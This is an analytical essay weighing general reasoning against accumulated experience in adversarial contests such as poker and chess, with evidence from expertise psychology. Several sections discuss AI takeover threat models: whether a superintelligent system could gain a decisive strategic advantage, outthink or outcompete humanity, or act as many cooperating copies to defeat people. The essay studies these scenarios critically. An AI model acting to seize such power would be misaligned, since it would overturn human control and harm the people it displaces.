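# Does Superior General Reasoning Beat Accumulated Domain Experience in Adversarial Settings?

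## What is being compared, and why it is hard to compare

A player can win a contest by working out good moves on the spot or by using what they learned from earlier contests. Most winners do both, and psychologists, military historians and AI researchers have all asked how far one can substitute for the other. In poker, for example, a gifted mathematician who learned the rules this morning might play two-player Texas Hold'em against a professional with twenty years' experience. Each player receives two private cards, the dealer reveals up to five shared cards in stages, and there are up to four rounds of betting. A player wins the pot by having the better hand at the end or by getting the other player to fold, so a bold bet on poor cards can win.

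*Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020) lists what a strong player needs: judging how good a hand is and might become, betting and bluffing unpredictably, estimating which cards an opponent may hold, keeping enough money in reserve to survive bad luck, and staying calm after losses. The mathematician could work out the odds and the size of the reserve from probability theory, but not how this professional bets when bluffing.

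Who wins when a clever newcomer meets an experienced opponent, by how much, and how soon does the answer change? This matters for AI because a system that reasoned better than any person would still be a newcomer in most of the fields where people compete. How fast it could come to dominate a field depends partly on how much its inexperience would hold it back.

### Terms

General reasoning is the ability to work out good actions in problems one has not met before. Intelligence tests approximately measure it in people. Domain experience is the knowledge and skill that come from acting in a particular field and seeing the results, including what is hard to write down. Transfer is the part of skill or knowledge gained in one domain that still helps in another, as when a mathematician uses probability to play cards. An adversarial setting is a contest in which an opponent wants the player to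 fail and changes behaviour in response to the player's. Weather forecasting is hard but not adversarial, because the weather does not respond to forecasts.

How fast a newcomer improves depends on learning efficiency (the gain in performance per trial, game or observation) and feedback rate (the number of informative trials a domain allows in a given time). Feedback rates differ enormously between domains. *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) analysed a year of hands from an online poker site, and the busiest account had taken part in about 765,000 of them, whereas a general may see one or two wars in a career. Some trials also give little feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Sotala, 2016) contrasts weather forecasters, who face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, with intelligence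 analysts, who may never find out. Someone can therefore spend twenty years in a post and have very few informative trials.

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the opponents together can no longer stop the leader from getting its way. The term comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a project to build machine intelligence would have a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead, in technology and otherwise, were "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A leader can have such an advantage without using it. Bostrom's closest historical example is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. It may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, but it did not use its monopoly to impose a world order.

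Later writers have mostly kept this high standard for a "decisive strategic advantage". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term for a position that allows overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough for an AI system to pose a catastrophic risk to human society even if it could never rule. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Being the better player is a much weaker advantage than any of these. The professional may beat the mathematician every night for a year and still not have a decisive advantage, because the mathematician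 can stop playing.

### Three questions in one

"Who wins?" can mean who wins the first encounter or who wins after both sides have learned. If those answers differ, a third question is how long the initial loser takes to overtake the winner. People often argue about one of these questions using evidence about another.

Elo ratings help to keep them apart. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player leads another by d points, the leader's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half, is

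E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player who leads by 200 rating points has an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 1/1.316 = 0.76, or 76 points from a hundred games. A lead of 400 gives 0.91, about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point, so 0.75 could mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or half wins and half draws. Ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable.

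Now suppose a newcomer starts 300 points behind, with an expected score of 0.15, and each game adds ten points to the newcomer's strength and four to the opponent's. (The numbers are invented, and real learning usually slows down.) The gap closes by six points a game and is gone after fifty games. The experienced player's lead lasts five days at ten games a day, but five centuries if the "games" are wars that come once in ten years. Learning efficiency is the same in both cases, and only the feedback rate differs. The newcomer may also never catch up, because its progress levels off too low or because the first defeat ends the contest, as sometimes happens in war.

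Luck makes even the first encounter hard to interpret. Palomäki and colleagues present a simulation of 900 equally skilled poker players, who each win on average 3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 80 (the big blind is the minimum bet, here one euro). After 200,000 hands, the luckiest player is more than €15,000 ahead and the unluckiest about €5,000 behind. With the same average and standard deviation, and assuming normally distributed results, a player has about a 51.5% chance of being in profit after 100 hands and a 56% chance after 1,500. An edge of 20 big blinds per 100 hands raises those chances to 60% and 83%. Potter van Loon and colleagues estimate that skill outweighs chance from about 1,500 hands across the players in their data. If the mathematician came out ahead after one evening, that would therefore be little evidence of greater skill.

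### Why reasoning and experience are hard to separate

Able people tend to learn more from the same experience. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems have similar built-in knowledge and similar practice on tasks that neither could foresee, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. On this view, intelligence shows in how quickly performance improves with practice, while the level of performance at any moment reflects a mixture of intelligence, built-in knowledge and practice. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general ability to become good at it. Experienced professionals are probably fairly able too, so comparing "clever" people with "experienced" ones rarely separates ability from experience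 cleanly.

The poker evidence complicates this a little. In *Roles of domain knowledge and working memory capacity in components of skill*, Meinz, Hambrick and colleagues (2012) tested 155 people, from beginners to experienced players, on their knowledge of poker, components of poker skill and working memory capacity, which is roughly how much a person can hold in mind while thinking about it. According to Hahn and Kellogg (2018), the effects were additive, meaning that working memory and knowledge each helped but neither made the other more valuable. That counts against the idea that able players make better use of the same knowledge. The study can't show whether they acquired their knowledge faster, because it tested people only once.

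The effect of experience is also hard to separate from differences in who keeps playing. In the data of Potter van Loon and colleagues, the average loss was 104 big blinds per 100 hands when each player counts equally, but 6.6 when each hand counts equally, so people who play more lose far less per hand. Practice may have improved them, or losing players may have run out of money and stopped, leaving the better players to play more of the hands. The researchers mention both possibilities, but totals like these cannot distinguish between them.

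Some of what we call experience is reasoning that someone did earlier and remembered. Serious online poker players post detailed breakdowns of their hands on forums, where others check the mathematics, and the next time a similar hand comes up they recall the conclusion in a second. Sotala describes the same pattern more generally, drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of firefighters and other experts. Novices deliberate, often badly, because they don't know which facts matter, while experts recognise a familiar situation and know the usual response without deliberating. In an unfamiliar situation, experts do have to reason by imagining how events might unfold, but they still rely on what experience has taught them could plausibly happen.

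An AI model trained on human writing blurs the line further, since it starts with other people's recorded experience. Bostrom listed "digesting the Internet" among the ways a machine might improve quickly, and the internet includes poker forums. Such a model may never have played a hand and still not be a beginner in the way the mathematician is. Chollet warns that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a system, which hides how well it copes with what is new to it.

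People can also buy experience. Companies sell records of online hands, and Frey, Williams and Albino (2016) report in *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty* that most online experts use software to build dossiers on their opponents. If the professional plays online, the mathematician could study thousands of the professional's past hands before playing. But these records leave out whatever the players did not or could not write down. Palomäki and colleagues doubt, for instance, that study alone teaches emotional control, because it is hard to practise losing large sums of money without losing them.

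The same problem arises in the dispute over whether intelligence brings power. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues plausibly that being smarter at chess means being able to win with fewer resources. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could give most opponents a rook and still win. But Carlsen has also spent most of his life playing chess, so although the example shows that skill can make up for missing pieces, it doesn't show that reasoning can make up for missing experience.

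### What an opponent adds

In an ordinary task the facts may be hard to find, but nobody is hiding them. A poker opponent hides his cards, looks for habits to exploit, and changes his play once the other player has figured out his strategy. Responding to his bets helps a player make better decisions but also gives the opponent information.

Frey and colleagues studied how players handle this, using 1.75 million two-player hands of online Hold'em. They compared "sharks", whose average earnings were positive, with "fish", the less profitable half of the losing players. For each group, they measured how well a player's own cards and the opponent's bets together predict the player's bets. Together these predicted bets about equally well in both groups. But the bets of fish depended more on the opponent's bets alone, so an observer could learn the pattern from public information. The bets of sharks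 depended more on the combination of public bets and private cards, which Frey and colleagues call encryption. A player who always folds to a large raise is much easier to read than one whose response also depends on cards nobody else can see. The study's data cannot show whether talent or practice produces encryption.

Pure reasoning offers the newcomer a partial defence. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, game theory guarantees that there is a strategy, the Nash equilibrium, that no opponent can beat on average, however well he knows it. A player who could compute it would not need an opponent model, meaning a picture of how a particular opponent behaves and errs. But the mathematician cannot compute it for full poker in his head, and a player who sticks to it passes up extra profit from the opponent's mistakes. To take that profit, he needs evidence of what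 mistakes that particular opponent makes.

Opponents also learn, and they adjust to whoever they are playing. Frey and colleagues cite experiments with simple economic games in which chess grandmasters reasoned through many levels of "he thinks that I think" against one another, but fewer against novices. Some opponents also interfere with what others learn. Palomäki and colleagues observe that skilled poker players may have reason to mislead novices on forums, and that unfriendly remarks at the table help to push people into "tilt", angry and reckless betting after a run of losses. In one online survey, 88% of players admitted to severe tilt at least once in the previous six months. Experience of an adversary can therefore go out of date, and some of it may be false because the adversary was being deceptive.

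### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments can cover cases that nobody can set up as an experiment, such as a machine far cleverer than any person, but they depend on premises that nobody has been able to test at that scale.

Correlational studies compare people's test scores and years of practice with their results. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter. The coefficient depends heavily on what one correlates. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked poker players by their results in one half-year and again in the next, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.10. When they sorted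 the players into ten groups by their earlier results and compared group averages, giving more weight to those who played more, the correlation was 0.93, because averaging had removed most of the luck. The main additional problem in studies of ability and expertise is that the weakest people have often dropped out before anyone measures them. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, examined whether general ability still predicts performance beyond the beginner's level and found the evidence difficult to interpret.

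Laboratory games let researchers control who knows what by removing most of what makes experience valuable, and Palomäki and colleagues complain that the likeness between such a task and its real counterpart often has to be taken on faith. Field studies observe real experts at real work, but nobody assigns experience at random and the right answer may never become known. Wars have determined opponents and the highest stakes, but they are few, no two are alike, and the stronger side is usually stronger in men and weapons, which doesn't mean it reasons better.

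Matches against game-playing machines produce exact scores, but the machine may have had more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime, so it may win through experience as much as reasoning. Researchers can test general-purpose AI models on games invented for the purpose, though it is hard to be sure that the training data contained nothing similar. The record of such models against real opponents is the most direct evidence, but also the messiest, because it depends on what companies and victims choose to disclose, and failed attempts often leave no trace.

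## Arguments that intelligence does or does not bring power

Humanity has not yet competed with a mind far more intelligent than any person, so the claim that such a mind would win rests mainly on argument. Most of these arguments start from cases where the more intelligent party won. But the winner usually had more knowledge, practice or allies as well, and it is easy to credit intelligence with what those advantages contributed.

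### Humans and other animals

Introductions to the risks of advanced AI often begin by pointing out that humans rule over stronger and faster animals because humans are smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares called the first chapter of their book "Humanity's Special Power". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
- A machine could surpass humans in intelligence by a similar margin, or a larger one.
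- Such a machine would therefore come to dominate humans.

The comparison with chimpanzees is also one answer to the objection that geniuses don't run the world. People differ from each other in intelligence far less than they differ from chimpanzees, so we may learn little from the careers of geniuses about a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

Two arguments make it plausible that a machine could be much more intelligent than humans. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's argument from evolution that large gains in intelligence do not always need enormous increases in hardware, since the human brain is only about four times the size of the chimpanzee's. Sotala adds that the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of neurons all limit human intelligence. These limits are unrelated to the point at which more intelligence would stop being useful, so it would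 be a coincidence if the two matched. Neither argument shows how hard such a machine would be to build.

The claim that humans dominate because of their intelligence is shakier. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace disputes it by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of other people, who shared and accumulated discoveries over thousands of years. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other ways for strangers to work together. Human-level intelligence without any of this gets you, in Grace's words, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Greater intelligence also does not always bring control, since elephants are smarter than gnats but do not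 rule them.

The timing supports her. Humans existed for hundreds of thousands of years before technology gave them much power, and the change came too fast for better brains to be a likely cause. On the other hand, chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated almost nothing, so the human ability to accumulate knowledge still looks like a mental difference, even if it is partly a talent for copying and communicating. The comparison between species therefore supports the view that intelligence gives an enormous advantage in the long run but very little at the first encounter. An AI could skip most of the wait if it could acquire the knowledge humans already have.

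### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success depends largely on accumulated culture, and some of his best evidence comes from lost explorers. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. None of the men aboard survived, although Inuit families had long lived in the area by hunting seals. In Australia in 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills wasted away at Cooper Creek while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers did not prepare it in the way that protected the Yandruwandha. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha and survived.

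The explorers were presumably about as intelligent as their neighbours, but they lacked techniques that had built up over generations. Often nobody knew why a particular step in these techniques mattered, which made it very hard to work out from first principles. The explorers' deaths show that ordinary human intelligence could not replace local knowledge in the time available, but they leave open what a far greater intelligence could do. The case is also not adversarial, since the Arctic does not adapt to defeat visitors. Outsiders have sometimes won quickly against opponents on foreign ground, as the conquistadors did.

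One reply is that an AI can learn culture by reading, since books now describe dangers like that of nardoo. Grace largely accepts this, and guesses in the AI Impacts essay that AI systems would easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating, which would put them in a better position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. But people also learn by copying habits and directly from one another, and some knowledge is built into objects. A factory's owner can profit from its builders' knowledge without being able to state it, while someone who has only read about the factory is in a worse position than the owner.

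One more mind may add little, even with full access to what is known. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, who was famous for his brilliance. Grace concludes that we should not expect an entity somewhat smarter than a person to design better weapons than a project on that scale.

Whether a machine that surpasses the best human also surpasses society depends on how people's efforts combine. If no individual can solve a mathematical problem, humanity as a whole can't either, so the first machine to solve it overtakes all of society while barely surpassing the best mathematician. Grace grants this in a footnote. The quality of the best single mind also decides a chess game. Producing weapons for a war depends more on the combined work of many people, as the Manhattan Project did, and fighting the war is probably somewhere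 in between.

### How far a machine could improve on human expertise

Sotala asks what human experts can do and how much better a machine might do it. He starts from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He treats this as a matter of prediction, in the sense that a more intelligent agent needs fewer observations to learn which of its actions will succeed. Klein's experts predict by recognising patterns or by simulating what might happen, and Sotala considers both methods.

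According to Klein, people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps, perhaps because working memory cannot hold more. In one of his examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate, but it went wrong because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had promised. A machine could include thousands of factors and, because its model would be explicit, add the government's caution once the error was discovered. It could also research several parts of a problem at once.

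Sotala then argues that moderately larger simulations might bring drastic gains in real-world capability. His evidence is that "superforecasters", the best performers in a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Sotala thinks the superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors. But in that case something else made them better, perhaps skill at choosing the right factors. A machine that could handle ten thousand variables would not automatically have that skill, so this step of the argument seems weak.

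Experience with feedback can produce sound intuition only in high-validity environments, where cues reliably predict outcomes. Sotala argues that validity depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorological theory showed which cues mattered. He suggests that the behaviour of individual people could become more predictable in the same way, since by 2015 software could already judge personality from Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than friends could. But those Facebook users, unlike an adversary, were not trying to fool the software.

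Learning efficiency matters most for a newcomer. Sotala cites a 50-year study of exceptionally talented young people, which found that differences in ability affected later achievement even within the top 1%. In the bottom quarter of that 1%, 3.8% earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the top quarter and 19% of a group selected at the level of one in 10,000. So the benefits of ability do not seem to run out within the human range. How far they continue above it is a guess, and patents do not measure success against an opponent.

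The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time however fast the learner thinks. Sotala replies that a learner can also get feedback from records. Chess players try to predict a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then look it up, and they spend more time on such study than on playing live opponents. An AI could test its predictions against the vast record of human interaction online. It could also master software security and mathematics with little outside contact, though physics would probably require new experiments.

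This is a good answer wherever the records cover what the learner needs to know. It is weaker against an opponent, because records of how people behaved towards somebody else can't show how a particular general or poker player will respond to a newcomer who plays unlike anyone before. Sotala recognises part of the difficulty. A program can practise Go against itself because the rules specify the game completely, but it can simulate people only as well as it currently understands them, and it needs outside data to find the errors in that understanding.

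Sotala also accepts firm limits to prediction. Small measurement errors grow over time, so looking further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements. Political forecasts are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and approach chance at three to five years. No machine could therefore write a plan for world conquest that allowed for everything. Sotala thinks it wouldn't need to, because an expert player beats a novice by adapting better as the game develops, without computing the whole game at the first move. He concludes only that nobody can rule out an AI developing great real-world capabilities in a fairly short time.

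Yudkowsky made a stronger claim for reasoning from little evidence in a 2008 passage, which a reader quotes in a comment at Understanding AI. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He may be right, but physics is a favourable case because a few compact laws hold everywhere. No such laws determine how a particular poker professional bets when bluffing, and a superintelligence could not work that out from three frames of his face.

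### Moves the weaker side cannot foresee

A stronger mind might not need to know its opponents well if it could choose moves that they had never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion to If Anyone Builds It, say that when Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, an amateur should look for what he has missed. They call this relative efficiency. One party is efficient relative to another in a domain if the other cannot predict any of its mistakes there. Carlsen may well make losing moves against the chess program Stockfish, but an ordinary player could not point them out. The skill gap has to be large, because a player who is only moderately stronger will sometimes make blunders that the weaker player recognizes.

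If that is right, people should not count on a superintelligence making a mistake they can already name. But the qualification "within a domain" matters, because a newcomer's mistakes may be quite predictable to someone who knows something the newcomer has had no chance to learn. For example, a farmer who knows which bridge floods every spring can predict where a brilliant invading general will get stuck.

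Their real-life example of something smarter than any human is the stock market. Someone who buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario should not expect to get rich, since other traders also know the game and the price already reflects it. This is a fair illustration of relative efficiency, but the market is hard to beat because it combines what many traders know. The example therefore fits Grace's view of where human power comes from at least as well as it fits the idea of a single superior reasoner.

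Greater intelligence also helps only if there are better moves to find. No intelligence can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and the AI Impacts essay lists kinds of task that seem to have little of it. Forks are already about as good as they can be, and long-range weather forecasting quickly becomes intractable. She expects more headroom in competitive tasks, where being better than one's opponent remains useful for as long as the opponent keeps competing. This is a large concession here, because all adversarial settings are competitive.

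The lead may still be smaller than it looks if opponents acquire similar tools. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence attorneys, which leaves everything as it was before. She thinks an AI system should be compared with people who have the best available AI. A reader objects in a comment below the essay that if AI is better than a human, two AIs working together will beat a human working with an AI, because the human slows the partnership down. That seems most likely in fast contests, since the human's delays would matter little in a slow one, such as a negotiation lasting months.

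### Authority, trust and copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that people link intelligence to power by defining intelligence loosely. Defining it as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means something like skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height.

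Some writers seem to make it true by definition that greater intelligence brings power. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* treats a machine more intelligent than all humans as one that decides what happens even against active human opposition, and adds that the argument needs no further steps. The dispute is then about whether anyone will build such a machine, and whether a system that is superb at mathematics and programming would count as one.

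Intelligence can reasonably be defined by what it does. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares this to defining an engine as anything that converts other forms of energy into motion, which covers both a rocket engine and a hamster wheel. But Stalin's achievements are a poor measure of his own ability, because he commanded a state, and its soldiers, police and officials carried out most of what he achieved. A fairer measure would be how he would have done from an equal start in many different settings. Carlsen's rook handicap is roughly such a test, though only for chess.

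Patel's view that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate is harder to answer. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives him a lot of authority. This kind of power works somewhat like the password to a bank account, which lets in whoever has it, however clever other people are. Hackers sometimes get in without the password, but it is hard to think of anyone who took over a whole society in a similar way.

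Grace's figures point in the same direction. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but hardly domination. The usual reply, as in the animal argument, is that all humans are much alike. Grace answers with chess, where about 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800. She acknowledges that the latter range comes from guesses on an internet forum. A bigger problem is that the spread of ratings, like Carlsen's own strength, partly reflects practice. Neither side has established how large human differences in intelligence are on the relevant scale.

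Suppose Charlotte is cleverer than David, but David starts with more money and more allies. Charlotte's share of control might grow until she overtakes him, or David might use his money and allies to gain more of both and stay ahead. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect the more intelligent side to win, and the arguments from animals and chess don't provide one.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds,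 since rich countries can afford the schooling and health care that raise test scores.

Even if Patel is right, humans could lose to a group of AIs. A reader's reply to Patel imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model cooperating towards shared goals. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky thinks that even AI systems only about as capable as humans would be a problem.

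Copying an AI system could also shrink the experience gap. If a thousand copies each play one evening of poker and pool what they learn, they gain nearly three years' worth of evenings in one night. But this works only where a domain allows many trials at once, and a thousand copies advising the same general would all be learning from the same war. Near-identical copies are also likely to share weaknesses, so an opponent who learns to beat one may be able to beat them all.

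### Premises that need evidence

Several of these disagreements are about quantities that would have to be measured. One is how much general ability still adds once people have practised, which matters for whether the small effect of IQ on income is typical. Another is how much of what experienced competitors know has been written down. A model that has read nearly everything should do well against real opponents if most of that knowledge is in writing, and should make beginners' mistakes if much of it is not. A third is how quickly opponents adapt to an unfamiliar style of play, since an unforeseen move may work only once.

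Recorded contests between people can't directly test the premise about a mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, because they all involve much smaller gaps in general reasoning. Machines have far outperformed people at particular games, but usually after enormous amounts of practice at them. Any estimate of what such a mind could do in a domain new to it therefore has to extrapolate, and the further it extrapolates, the more it depends on whether the benefits of intelligence keep growing at the same rate.

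## Intelligence scores and years of practice in chess, work, gunnery and trading

Psychologists have tried to measure how much general ability still improves performance once people have practised. They usually give people an intelligence test, find out how long each has been playing or working, and see how well each measure predicts performance. Much of this research is on chess because tournament players have Elo ratings, which reflect their results against opponents. Some of the largest samples come from the American armed forces, which test recruits before training them.

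These studies compare people who differ in both ability and experience, and hardly any pit a clever newcomer against an experienced opponent. They are therefore most useful for estimating how much practice makes up for a given difference in ability.

### Chess

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) averaged the results of 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with speed of thought and 0.22 with knowledge such as vocabulary. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in skill. The team later corrected some of its figures, and Hambrick and colleagues give the corrected average as 0.22. They add that chess-specific measures usually predict skill much better, and cite one that correlated at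 0.68 with players' ratings.

Chess skill correlated most strongly with numerical ability (0.35), followed by verbal ability (0.19) and visual and spatial ability (0.13).

Chess players score about half a standard deviation (7 or 8 points on most IQ scales) above other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* This correlation can't show that ability makes people better at chess. Playing chess might have raised their ability, or people with higher ability might be more likely to take it up, or to do well and keep playing. *Intelligence and chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2002) describes an old experiment in Zaire that helps a little to separate these explanations. Frank and D'Hondt tested 90 children of about 14, then randomly assigned them to a year of chess classes or to a control class. Five of the 18 parts of the tests, including spatial aptitude and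 two parts on numerical ability, predicted which children in the chess class would play well a year later. Since the researchers measured ability first and decided who had lessons, the children's prior interest in chess is unlikely to explain the result. But the chess class also did better than the controls on numerical and verbal tests at the end, so chess may also improve test scores.

Cognitive ability seems to matter less among better players. Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill of 0.32 in young players but 0.11 in adults. The corrected figures by level are 0.33 for unranked players and 0.10 for ranked ones. At face value, general reasoning helps people learn chess and then largely stops helping. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued something similar, because he thought experts acquire other mechanisms, such as a large memory of familiar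 positions, and rely on those instead.

Burgoyne and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way. Nearly all the ranked players were adults with Elo ratings, and nearly all the unranked ones were children who took a written test of chess skill. The gap could reflect differences in age or skill level, or the fact that a written chess test resembles an intelligence test more than a tournament does. When the researchers compared groups of rated players averaging above and below 2000, neither group showed a significant correlation, and the two correlations did not differ significantly.

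### What selection does to a correlation

There is also a purely statistical reason why ability predicts less among experts. Suppose each IQ point is worth 10 Elo points, and everything else, including practice, spreads players' ratings with a standard deviation of 260. (The numbers are invented.) In the general population IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so differences in IQ alone spread ratings by 150 points. If IQ is unrelated to everything else, its correlation with rating is

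150 / √(150² + 260²) = 0.50.

Now take a club of experts whose IQs are much alike, with a standard deviation of 5. IQ spreads their ratings by only 50 points, and the correlation falls to

50 / √(50² + 260²) = 0.19.

IQ now accounts for less than 4% of the differences in rating instead of 25%, but each IQ point still adds as much to a member's rating as before. A member with an IQ 15 points higher than an otherwise equal member's would still have a lead of 150 Elo points and an expected score of 0.70. Psychologists call this effect range restriction. Because of it, IQ can correlate only weakly with rating among experts and still give the cleverer of two players a large advantage.

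Range restriction probably explains only part of the pattern in chess. In the studies that reported full IQ scores, players had an average IQ of 120.5, but the standard deviation averaged 14.8, about the same as in the general population. Chess ratings were more restricted, with an average standard deviation of 148 in the ranked samples, compared with the 200 for which Elo designed his system.

Selecting people for skill can distort the results further. In *Does chess need intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007) studied 57 children, about 11 years old on average, from school chess clubs in Oxfordshire. The children took four parts of a standard intelligence test and a 55-item chess test. The researchers estimated each child's hours of practice from interviews and a questionnaire for parents, and had the children keep diaries for about half a year. In the whole group, chess test scores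 correlated at 0.55 with IQ and at 0.90 with practice (on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling of hours as an equal step). Age and gender accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57%, and adding practice raised it to 86%. IQ still made a small separate contribution once practice was included.

The researchers then looked separately at 23 boys who played in competitions. These boys had an average IQ of 133, compared with 114 for the other children, and had practised for roughly 600 hours, compared with 80. But within this elite group, boys with higher IQs tended to have lower chess ratings (a correlation of −0.51).

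They had also practised less, as one would expect if both ability and practice help a child into the elite group. A boy of ordinary ability gets in only by practising a great deal, while a very bright boy can get in with less. Within the elite group, brighter boys therefore tend to have practised less, even though brighter children practised more in the sample as a whole. Once Bilalić and colleagues took practice into account, the negative effect of IQ shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Someone who tested only the elite boys might conclude that intelligence is a handicap at chess, even though these boys had strikingly high IQs.

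These figures are imprecise because they come from only 23 boys. Even so, this one group noticeably lowered a correlation in the meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues. Full IQ scores correlated with chess skill at only 0.10 with the Oxfordshire elite included, but at 0.24 without them, which is in line with the other measures of ability.

### Whether brighter players learn faster

Tests at a single moment can't show how people reached their level. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues, 2019) tracked the half-yearly ratings of 90 Austrian tournament chess players, aged between 10 and 77, from 1994 to 2016. It measured practice by the number of tournament games played. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline in old age. On this evidence,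 intelligence and practice multiply each other's effects to some extent, as one would expect from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill.

Practice still explained more of the variation in ratings than intelligence did. Hess reports in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master* that practice alone accounted for 34% of it, intelligence alone for 5%, and the two together for 47%. In a statement, the University of Graz, where some of the researchers worked, described the two factors as equally important, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. The university also reported that numerical ability helped most, perhaps because players with more of it calculate moves better, but that it was no substitute for practice even in old age.

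The statistician Bruno Wiesend thinks the main result is wrong. In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022), he objects that the players took the intelligence test only once in 22 years, and that they had volunteered after being offered information about their own intelligence and personality. Their numerical scores had two peaks, at about 98 and 126, which suggests two different kinds of volunteer. He also complains that David Hambrick, the journal's editor for the paper, had recently written an article with one of its authors. The journal looked into his complaints and did not change the paper.

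Wiesend's most serious objection is that the analysis treated each player's roughly 20 ratings as independent, as if there were some 1,800 players instead of 90. That makes any pattern look more certain than it is. When he ran the same kind of model on 90 randomly chosen German players and gave each an individual curve, the number of games played had a moderate effect in youth and none in adulthood. He suggests that strong players simply enjoy playing more. However, his German data contained no IQ scores, so he couldn't test whether brighter players gain more from practice. The claim that they do may well be true, but a sample of 90 volunteers is weak evidence for it.

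Most of the other studies that looked for such an effect did not find one. Meinz and colleagues found that working memory and knowledge helped poker players independently of each other. Hambrick and colleagues describe similar results for 57 pianists sight-reading unfamiliar music. Practice accounted for 45% of the variation in performance and working memory for another 7%, and working memory was about as useful to those who had practised a lot as to those who had practised little. But both studies measured people at a single point in time, so the benefits of faster learning may appear entirely as effects of knowledge or practice.

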